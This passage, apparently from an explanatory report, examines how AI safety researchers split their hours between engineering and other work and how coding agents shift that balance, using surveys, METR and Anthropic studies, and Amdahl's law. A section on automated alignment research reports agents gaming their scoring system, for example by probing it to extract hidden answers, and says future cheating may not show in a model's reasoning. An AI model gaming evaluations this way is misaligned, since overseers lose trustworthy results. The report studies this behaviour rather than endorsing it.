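| Third junior | 24 h (60%) | 32 h (80%) |
| **Team** | **120 h (60%)** | **120 h (60%)** |

Engineering takes 60% of the team's time either way. But if the team divides the work by role, someone who interviews only the lead will hear 10%, and someone who interviews only the juniors will hear 80%. This could also explain how both of Owen's statements are true. If the lead started out as one of the juniors, the lead has gone from spending 80% of their time on engineering to 10%, but is still responsible for work that is mostly engineering.

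Adding two more juniors who each do 32 hours of engineering would also raise the team's engineering share to 66%, even if nobody else changed how they work. A figure for "safety researchers" therefore depends partly on the ratio of juniors to leads, and on whether the survey counts research engineers who build things for other people's projects.

### Are junior researchers just slower?

Juniors might spend more hours on engineering because it takes them longer. Perez recalls being "actively bad" on some of his own criteria, including implementation speed, about six months after he started doing research, and says he improved a lot with practice. Suppose an experiment takes a junior three hours to build and one hour to interpret, making engineering 75% of the work. If practice cuts the building time to one hour, engineering's share falls to 50% without any delegation.

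This works only if juniors are slower at engineering by a larger factor than at other things. If they also take three times as long to interpret a result, the share doesn't change. Juniors do seem to be slower at more than code, since Perez expects someone's first paper to take longer.

Experienced people may also take on harder engineering. In interviews in the last quarter of 2025, MATS found that the largest AI companies treat safety research and production work as separate roles. Production staff build safety measures into the company's models without making the models worse at other things, which takes software skills that people usually develop over years in industry. In a production role, someone with 15 years' experience could spend as much of the week on engineering as a junior researcher does elsewhere.

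Delegation and speed probably both contribute to the drop in engineering share. Owen's interviews favour delegation, because the senior participants connected the drop with managing others, but the questions didn't cover speed. One could separate the two explanations by comparing juniors with experienced researchers on the same agenda who manage nobody. The two groups should have similar engineering shares if delegation is the whole cause, and the experienced group's share should be lower if speed matters.

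Senior researchers who keep coding may also write a different kind of code. Perez, who supervises many projects, mostly writes the quick "de-risk" tests that he and Hughes recommend. Somebody else can then turn the successful ones into a larger codebase.

### What Perez looks for in a collaborator

Perez gives approximate weights to the qualities of his strong collaborators.

| Quality | Weight | Examples |
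|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45% | Testing a well-defined idea by the next day; designing the smallest useful experiment |
| Getting things to work | 25% | Working out why a method fails; choosing good next steps between meetings |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% | Picking research questions and ways to measure success |
| High-level direction | 10% | Finding important problems; noticing when a project is lost |
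| Clear communication | 5% | Plots and messages that take little time to understand |
| Other | 5% | Being a good teammate; being easy to manage |

The first two rows make up the 70% that Perez gives to "getting ideas to work quickly". Even as a description of skills, that 70% isn't all engineering, because it includes a good deal of ideation and interpretation. Designing a minimal experiment is ideation, and finding out why a method fails often means reading its outputs, which is interpretation.

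The weights don't cover interpretability, and Perez says they vary heavily with a person's role on the project. He and Hughes repeated the 70% figure in January 2025, and they don't seem to have published newer weights since coding agents became capable.

Perez comes closest to describing how researchers divide their hours when he discusses hard work. He says that productive hours in empirical research are often basically the time spent coding and running experiments. This suggests that the people he supervises spend a large share of their time on engineering, but he is giving advice on how to make progress and doesn't provide measurements.

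### What safety teams want, and what takes their time

MATS has also asked employers directly. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. They sorted researchers into three types:

- Connectors develop new research directions by linking theory with experiments.
- Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next.
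- Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful in it, but mainly manage people and projects.

Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted Iterators, as did organisations with fewer than ten staff. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers, because they needed more management as they grew. Small organisations rarely wanted another Connector, since most had formed around one founder's ideas. Their work is divided much like a mentored project, with one person setting the direction and several others carrying it out.

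Careers also develop differently for each type. An inexperienced Iterator can be useful almost immediately on a team with many experiments to run, and may later develop the judgement to lead a team. A Connector usually needs a long period of reading and argument before producing much. So two people of the same seniority could divide their time very differently, depending on their career paths.

But a researcher's type doesn't show how they divide their hours. yams and colleagues name Alex Turner as a Connector, although Turner described an empirical research day that included about six hours of coding. They call Perez the central example of an Iterator, but he now spends much of his time supervising.

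When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025, employers still strongly preferred Iterators. Technical organisations were limited mainly by a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Most of them expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experimental work. MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

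The shortage of supervisors shows why employers' hiring needs don't tell us how researchers spend their time. Supervision may be the scarcest thing a project needs, yet under Perez's rules it takes about an hour a week. Employers worry about it because few people can do it well and each can take on only a few juniors. If coding takes 30 hours a week but plenty of applicants are good at it, employers may hardly mention it.

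Job advertisements have the same limitation. Weronika (2026) analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. The board gives each posting one or more skill labels. Of the postings from AI companies, 39% were labelled software engineering, compared with only 2.9% of postings for leadership roles across all kinds of organisation. Of the leadership postings, 52% were labelled management.

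This is weak evidence that leaders do less engineering. The leadership group included directors and board members at policy organisations, who would never have written experiment code. Weronika also warns that the labels cover only the most important skills and that many senior jobs never appear on the board.

The same data show how often employers ask for research and software engineering in one person.

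| Employer | Postings labelled research | Of those, also labelled software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 239 | 46% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 117 | 38% |
| Non-profits | 205 | 21% |
| Universities | 196 | 12% |

Some of the difference comes from policy research, which is common at non-profits and doesn't require programming. A university could also expect its researchers to program without treating it as one of the job's main skills.

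### Research engineers and research scientists

Traditionally, a research scientist comes up with ideas and a research engineer builds what is needed to test them. Jan Leike described a similar division at DeepMind in 2018. Employers now say the two roles overlap much more.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Join the team* described the boundary between engineering and research as dissolved. A newer page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, keeps the statement that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering". Anthropic says all its papers have engineers among their authors, often as first author. The company has also advertised a single job with both titles, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*.

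Anthropic hasn't dropped the distinction altogether. It advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews. A title may therefore reflect how someone got the job more than what they do in it. The phrase "lots of engineering" is also vague, since it could mean ten hours a week or thirty.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team advertised separate jobs for research scientists and research engineers. It didn't expect engineers to have a PhD, and scientists needed either a PhD or comparable research skill. In its 2026 hiring post, the team describes a single role, "member of technical staff", in which some people lean towards engineering and others towards science. Its researchers have to be fairly skilled engineers, but the team mostly cares how productive they will be with coding agents. Applicants may use agents in every engineering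 interview.

Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, finds similar overlap in job descriptions from other companies. OpenAI has sought research engineers who can both improve very large computing systems and help build "the science behind the algorithms". A research scientist at Meta described a job that was mostly writing software, with an interview much like a software engineer's. These examples come from advertisements and individual accounts of AI work in general, so they show that job titles can be misleading but not how often.

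The balance between the roles can also shift with a team's goals. Shah told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that implementation is a harder problem than ideas when building safety features into Gemini, Google's main AI model, because hundreds of constraints interact and one change can have unpredictable effects elsewhere. This increases the demand for software engineering relative to machine-learning research. In its 2026 post, Google DeepMind likewise expects its safety team to spend a growing fraction of its effort putting its research into practice. The team's engineering share could therefore rise even if its senior members write less code each year.

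## What happens to researchers' hours when AI writes the code?

When a coding agent writes the code, researchers spend less time typing and more time specifying tasks, supervising the agent and checking its work. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the estimates from 2022 and 2024 describe an earlier way of working. Nobody seems to have published a new breakdown of safety researchers' hours, so the best evidence comes from software developers, staff at Anthropic and METR, and experiments in which agents did most of the research.

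### What developers did with their time in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first experiment. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task, so AI could not change the task's definition. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

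The 40-point gap between what developers believed and what METR measured comes from this trial. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, but developers would think it had taken about 80.

They were better at judging which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 without. This is mildly reassuring about the older estimates of researchers' time, which depend on comparing how long familiar activities take, not on imagining the same work without AI.

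The team labelled screen recordings by hand, and 74 of them, totalling 84 hours, were usable. When developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of the time and waiting took 4%, or about 11 and 5 minutes of a two-hour task. Much of the reviewing produced nothing they could use, since developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

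Safety researchers might have gained more from the same tools. The projects in the trial were ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code, while a lot of research code is new and short. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with AI greatly speeding up work on small new projects. Models have improved a lot since the trial, so the recordings are better evidence about which new activities appear than about how long those activities take today.

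### Why METR could not repeat the experiment

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. Tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

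Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI reduces seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each. The total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks to the experiment, the measured saving will be 10%.

The same reluctance makes it hard to measure how researchers divided their time before they had AI agents, because few would give up their agents for a month so that someone could record their hours. The rough figures from 2022 and 2024 may therefore remain the best available baseline.

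### Slightly less time and much more output at Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August. On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They estimated that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%.

Anthropic also asked people how Claude affected the time they spent on each kind of task and how much they produced. For almost every kind, they reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. For example, someone who used to fix 20 bugs in ten hours a week might now fix 27 in nine hours. They would fix three bugs an hour instead of two, but would spend only one hour less on debugging each week.

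Individual results varied a lot around the averages. Some people spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug its code or understand code they hadn't written. Others kept going on problems they would previously have abandoned, or tested their work more thoroughly. Anthropic couldn't tell whether people who saved time spent it on more engineering, other work or reviewing Claude's output, or left work earlier.

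Respondents estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Since they used Claude for 59% of their work, that is about 16% of all their work, or a little over six hours of a 40-hour week if their percentages referred to hours. The extra work included data dashboards, documentation, and exploratory experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand.

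People still supervised most of what Claude did. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, and they tended to keep design and strategic decisions for themselves. One person estimated that their job had shifted "70%+ to being a code reviewer/reviser". But people interrupted Claude less between February and August 2025. The average number of messages a person sent per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and the average longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21.

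Anthropic published little about its safety researchers. In August, 7.5% of the Alignment and Safety team's Claude Code use was for front-end development, which means building the parts of a program that people see and click on. This was the highest share of any team. The team often used it to visualise data, so they were doing engineering to make results easier to interpret. Anthropic's questionnaire asked respondents to place their role on a scale from "all research" to "all engineering", but the published results don't compare productivity along that scale.

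The self-reported gains could be too high. Employees were rating their own company's product without anonymity, and they had to remember how they had worked a year before. Anthropic did see merged pull requests per engineer rise by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code, but that is a measure of code output, not evidence that people became 50% more productive overall.

Anthropic's more recent assessments of its models also draw on staff opinion, but to judge whether a model could do researchers' jobs. A model that falls well short of that can still change most of a researcher's day. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. It based this mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, because the model did too well on most of the automatic tests for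 them to be informative. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers".

### Timing people who work with agents

In a transcript analysis for METR covering seven technical staff in January 2026, Amy Deng estimated how much time Claude Code saved them. Deng divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person had typed at least one message in it. Each window counted only once, even if the person was using several agents at the same time. Deng used an AI model to estimate, from a summary of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand.

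Dividing the second figure by the first gave time savings of 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. Deng treats these savings as soft upper limits on productivity gains because they cover only tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code, including Cadillac tasks. In one person's sample of eight pull requests, Cadillac tasks made up about 47% of the hours the work was estimated to take without AI.

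Deng checked the AI's estimates against 34 human ones. The AI's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually higher. Several staff members also estimated their own savings for a few days, and every answer was below the figure from Deng's method. The median saving in METR's larger survey of technical workers was 3x, near the lower end of Deng's range.

The ten-minute windows could also miss work that agents create, such as reviewing their output. Suppose a researcher spends five minutes typing a request at 10:00, reads the result from 10:10 to 10:45, and types an approval at 10:46. The researcher has worked for about 40 minutes, but only two windows contain a message, so the method counts 20. If the task would have taken two hours by hand, the measured saving is 6x when the real one is about 3x. The method can also overcount working time when someone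 types one short message and then does something else for the rest of the window.

The person with the largest time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may save time, but this person may also have used the extra agents for less valuable tasks.

### A research day with agents

One empirical researcher who works mainly with Claude Code described a good day in 2026. The researcher has an idea, turns it into a specific experiment and gives an agent the background it needs. The agent runs the whole experiment on a rented GPU while the researcher does something else, then writes a report. The researcher reviews and edits the report and thinks about how the result fits with earlier ones, which often leads to the next idea. Several of these loops can run in parallel.

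Reviewing the AI's work takes more of this researcher's time than anything else. Fully checking every exploratory result isn't worth the effort, so the researcher looks for major mistakes and postpones closer checks until other work depends on the result. When an experiment is complicated, the researcher asks the agent for one short program that reproduces the main finding, then reads it in full and runs it.

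The researcher still does some engineering, but much of it now goes into the system that runs the experiments, including tools that start and stop rented machines, resume interrupted experiments and record how each result was produced. Supervising many agents is also tiring, so the researcher sometimes leaves them idle when no next experiment seems worth running. The account doesn't report how many hours any of this takes, and people who enjoy working with agents are probably more likely to write about it.

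The table below shows how agents might change the invented day from the start, in which a researcher spent 5.5 of 8 hours on engineering. In the changed day, the researcher runs more experiments and still works eight hours.

| Work | By hand | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reading results | 1.25 h | 2.5 h |
| Tracing the cause of an odd result | 1.5 h | 1.5 h |
| Choosing the next experiments | 0.5 h | 1.0 h |
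| Drafting test prompts | 1.0 h | 0.5 h |
| Writing and fixing code | 2.5 h | 0.25 h |
| Telling agents what to build | – | 0.75 h |
| Checking agents' code | – | 1.0 h |
| Launching runs | 0.5 h | – |
| Plots and updates | 0.75 h | 0.5 h |
| **Total** | **8.0 h** | **8.0 h** |

Time spent writing and fixing code falls by 90%, but engineering falls from 69% of the day to 50% if it includes instructing agents and checking their code, or to 28% if it doesn't. The same person could therefore give either answer to a survey that asks about "coding" without specifying whether it includes this supervision.

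### What people still did in an automated experiment

Agents can also take over choosing experiments, at least for some problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

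The score was the "performance gap recovered":

(new method − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, and a new method reaches 75%, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. So the comparison doesn't show that the agents got more done per hour, but buying another 800 agent-hours is much easier than hiring more researchers.

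| Part of the project | What people did | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Chose the question and the score | – |
| Setup | Built three test datasets and the system for scoring results | – |
| Ideas | Gave each agent a vague starting direction | Proposed specific methods |
| Experiments | Tuned the existing methods for comparison | Wrote code and trained models |
| Analysis | Looked for cheating; tried the best methods on new datasets | Analysed results and shared findings |

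The seven days cover only the comparison methods. Wen and colleagues also put "substantial effort" into making the datasets difficult and hard to cheat on. They don't say how long this took or how many hours they spent checking the agents' work, though they say understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have.

A little human direction improved the agents' results a lot. Anthropic's announcement of the results, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that agents without different starting points quickly settled on similar ideas. They still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline, but well below agents that were given different starting points. Giving agents a fixed sequence of steps made their results worse, because they couldn't run a small test before committing to a full experiment.

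The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics dataset, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak model. Agents also found a way to extract the hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score went up. After the researchers patched the system, the agents found new ways to cheat.

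Even legitimate results needed further tests. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two kinds of task the agents had not used to develop it. The second-best worked on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. Without these tests, someone relying on the score of 0.97 would have overestimated how useful the methods were.

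In a follow-up, Anthropic had agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. It compared these methods with proposals from 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. On deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap to a perfect score on average, and the agents' methods closed 85%. But the agents could test and improve their methods, sometimes more than 150 times in one run, while the researchers could not revise theirs. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

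This time an AI model did much of the checking too. Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. A person spending ten minutes on each transcript would have needed nearly seven full-time weeks. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that Opus 4.8 caught most of the cheating, because attempts still tended to show up in the written reasoning of the model being checked. If attempts stop showing up there in future models, people might have to spend more time checking even as agents improve.

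Both experiments used problems with a numerical score, which most safety research lacks. An agent could have written the AuditBench team's code for training away confessions, for example, but only after someone decided the confessions were a problem. Researchers may therefore spend some of the time they save on experiments working out what to measure, which Anthropic expects could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

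### Does review become the constraint?

The clearest evidence on review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

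AI probably explains only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. This gave a gain of about 1.5x by April 2026. The rest of the increase reached everyone at the same time, so it could have come from AI or from something else. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

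The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
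| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved without comment roughly twice as many as before. So the review load can double without doubling the hours people spend on it, because they can read less carefully or let an AI system do the review.

After the target came in, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is elapsed time, which may include waiting, and He and colleagues didn't measure how many hours reviewers spent reading.

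Code quality didn't obviously suffer. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes needed no more rounds of review. But these measures can miss bugs that take a long time to appear or code that becomes harder to maintain.

The company's experience may partly carry over to research, since much research code resembles the company's newer codebases. Developers who adopted AI produced about 44% more pull requests in those codebases, but showed no clear gain in older ones. Managers gained the most, about 86%, probably because many had written little code before. If senior safety researchers also return to coding, their weeks could become more like those of their juniors.

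Agents save less time when a mistake would matter more, because researchers need to check the code more carefully. Suppose a piece of code takes two hours to write by hand. With an agent, the researcher spends 15 minutes describing the task and 30 minutes checking the result, and has a one-in-four chance of needing another hour to repair it. This takes one hour on average, so the agent saves half the time. If the code produces a paper's main result and the researcher spends 75 minutes checking it, the average rises to 1 hour 45 minutes and the agent saves only 15 minutes.

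Safety researchers have more reason than most developers to do the longer check. When commercial software breaks, a customer may complain and an engineer can reverse the change, but nobody complains about a silent fault like the missing chat template, which can end up in a published claim that a safety method works. An AI reviewer might catch such a bug by reading the code, but sometimes it shows only in the model's replies, which someone has to read.

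## If engineering takes most of the hours, how much would automating it speed up research?

If coding agents make engineering ten times as fast, someone who used to spend half their hours on it will finish the same work 1.8 times as fast, and someone who used to spend three quarters will finish it 3.1 times as fast. Both speedups are far below ten because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Gene Amdahl described the same limit in 1967 for computer programs that can run only partly in parallel, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI.

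### Amdahl's law for a researcher's hours

Take a project that needs 100 hours without AI, and call engineering's share of them p. Engineering then takes 100p hours and everything else takes 100(1 − p). If AI makes engineering s times as fast, the project needs 100(1 − p) + 100p/s hours. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). The table uses s = 10 and the two ends of the rough range from researchers' own estimates. It also shows the effect of spending ten hours, a tenth of the original project, on checking the agents' work.

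| | Engineering was 50% | Engineering was 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering hours left | 5 | 7.5 |
| Other hours | 50 | 25 |
| Speed-up | 1.8x | 3.1x |
| Ceiling, if engineering took no time | 2x | 4x |
| Speed-up with ten hours of checking | 1.5x | 2.4x |
| Engineering's share of remaining hours, before checking | 9% | 23% |

In both columns, checking takes longer than the remaining engineering. Halving the checking would save five hours, while doubling the agents' speed to 20x would save 2.5 or 3.75 hours, depending on the column.

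The last row shows how soon a measured share goes out of date. A researcher who spent half their hours on engineering before agents might now spend 9%. Putting 9% into the formula gives a ceiling of 1.1x, which is the most that still faster agents could add. It leaves out the 1.8x that the researcher has already gained, and multiplying the two gives the original ceiling of 2x. Using a share from 2022 to estimate what the next generation of agents will add gives too high a figure, because it includes gains that researchers have already made.

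### Doing more work instead of finishing sooner

The formula gives the time saved on a fixed piece of work, which METR distinguishes from a gain in value. People who get faster tools often take on more work. John Gustafson argued in 1988 that computer users who get a faster machine tend to run larger problems on it.

If a researcher still spends 50 of every 100 hours on engineering but does it ten times as fast, those 50 hours cover engineering that used to take 500, while the amount of other work stays the same. In the simplest model Kwa uses for Anthropic, the researcher's output rises by the square root of ten, or about 3.2x, well above the 2x ceiling from Amdahl's law.

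Kwa also used Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code to test the assumption of a fixed mix. If research needed code and other work in strict proportion, people who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code, because even if coding took no time, twice as much of the other work would fill their week. An eightfold rise would be impossible. But AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' code was very roughly 1.8 times as long when they could use AI. Allowing for that lowers Kwa's estimate of the overall gain to about 2x. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks the real increase in code could be closer to 2.5x, in which case the argument fails.

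The value of extra code depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a ceiling for research in which AI does a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power:

ceiling = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

When σ is zero, the inputs can't replace each other at all, and this is Amdahl's ceiling.

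*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimated σ for software at 0.25. If research were similar, the ceilings would rise from 2x and 4x to 2.5x and 6.3x. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows its estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

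| Measure of output | Size compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Excluding agents that work alone, commits rose by 140% and releases by 30%. The usual summary compares the same 30% with a rise of up to 180% in coding activity, which includes those agents and so slightly exaggerates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the team didn't estimate these agents' effect on releases because they can't release software directly.

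Demirer and colleagues say the gains shrink because people still have to review changes and launch products. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps overall but no rise in those apps' total use during their first three months. The new apps may be low quality, or users may need time to find them.

The 30% figure doesn't apply to safety research, because it measures releases rather than research findings, and a researcher can learn a lot from code that nobody else will ever run. But it does show that a very large increase in code can produce a small increase in finished work.

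### Hours do not measure importance

Amdahl's law weights each activity by how long it takes. For the researcher in the 2022 survey who spent 15% of their time on ideas, making that work ten times as fast would speed up the whole job by only 1.16x. But that researcher thought ideas had the most impact, and better ideas would mainly improve projects rather than shorten them. One of Owen's interviewees said more generally that automation's effect on research could be much larger or smaller than you would expect from the hours.

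Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents that had to supply the judgement as well as do the engineering. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the tabular data given to a model has changed in character.

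For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, rented GPUs and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what it wrote.

The agents handled the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing GPU machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to patch a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

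The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' initial ideas had been reasonable, and resembled the authors' own early approaches. The trouble began when those ideas had to be tested:

- The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using weak tests, and then spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could work.
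- AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.
- Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found better data but had most of the same problems, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

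Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and the core team is publicly sceptical of runaway AI progress. Anthropic has also released stronger models since. But reviewer bias is unlikely to explain a score of 1 or 2. With the models tested, a researcher could have handed over nearly all the engineering but would still have had to decide which negative results to believe and when to start again.

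*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts of research suited to AI would speed up overall progress only a little. By Amdahl's law, the overall gain depends on how much of the work those parts make up. It would be 1.1x if they were a tenth of the work, 2.0x if they were half, and 3.9x if they were three quarters.

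### When compute sets the pace

The speed-ups so far are in a researcher's working hours, and elapsed time can improve much less. In the earlier example, an experiment with a 12-hour run took 6.5 hours of the researcher's attention and 18.5 hours from start to finish. Making the five hours of engineering ten times as fast would cut attention to two hours, a 3.3x speed-up, but the experiment would still take 14 hours, a speed-up of only 1.3x. The researcher can work on other experiments during the run, as long as there is compute for them.

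Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much thinking, while its compute would keep growing at the usual rate. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run.

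| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | Experiments, if none had bugs | Experiments, if better designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x to 3x | 1.3x | 1.15x |
| 2 | 3.3x | 1.5x to 2x | Less than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20x | 2x to 5x | 2x to 4x |
| 4 | 2.5x to 10x | 2x to 5x | 2x to 5x |
| 5 | 3x to 10x | 1.05x | 1.1x to 1.15x |

The estimates of overall pace are ranges because the researchers were asked about different periods. Researcher 1, for example, thought that three years of progress would take two years and thirty years of progress would take ten. All five were guessing about something nobody had seen, and Forethought found them through professional contacts. Still, the highest estimate is only a 20x speedup from a 900-fold increase in thinking.

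They were also discussing AI companies' efforts to make models more capable, which often need very large runs. Forethought reports that a small experiment mostly takes coding time. Many safety experiments are small, so limited compute should take away less of the speedup that safety researchers get from automated engineering. A researcher who prompts an existing model may lose almost none of that speedup, while one who trains models on a crowded university cluster could lose most of it.

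In Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, its technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. The company estimated that the model sped up its overall progress by less than 2x, partly because promising ideas need testing at scale. It thought reaching 2x would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both ends of this. It puts the real gain in staff speed at about 1.55x, and argues that a gain of around 5x would be enough to double AI progress. Its rough formula for research progress is

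(speed of staff)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

If safety research depended on compute to the same degree and got no additional compute, the speedups of 1.8x and 3.1x from Amdahl's law would fall to 1.4x and 1.9x. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research also considers 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for staff speed.

### Can cheap experiments replace careful choice?

It makes sense to choose experiments carefully when each one takes days of coding, but if an agent can build one in an hour or two, a researcher might do better to try everything. Suppose 10% of ideas work if the researcher picks them quickly, and 25% work if the researcher thinks about each one for a day first. The table shows the average number of working days per success.

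| | Pick quickly | Think for a day first |
|---|---|---|
| Three days to build and test by hand | 30 days | 16 days |
| 0.3 days with agents | 3 days | 5.2 days |
| 0.3 days with agents, plus half a day to read each result | 8 days | 7.2 days |

In the second row, agents make it a waste of time to choose carefully what to try. But choosing carefully is slightly better again once the researcher has to read each result. Trying everything therefore works best when a result is easy to judge, such as a score on a reliable test, and worst when someone has to read transcripts to find out what happened.

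Testing more ideas also produces more false successes. If a test wrongly passes 5% of useless ideas, a researcher who tries ten useless ideas has about a 40% chance of getting at least one apparent success. Ruling out each one takes extra time.

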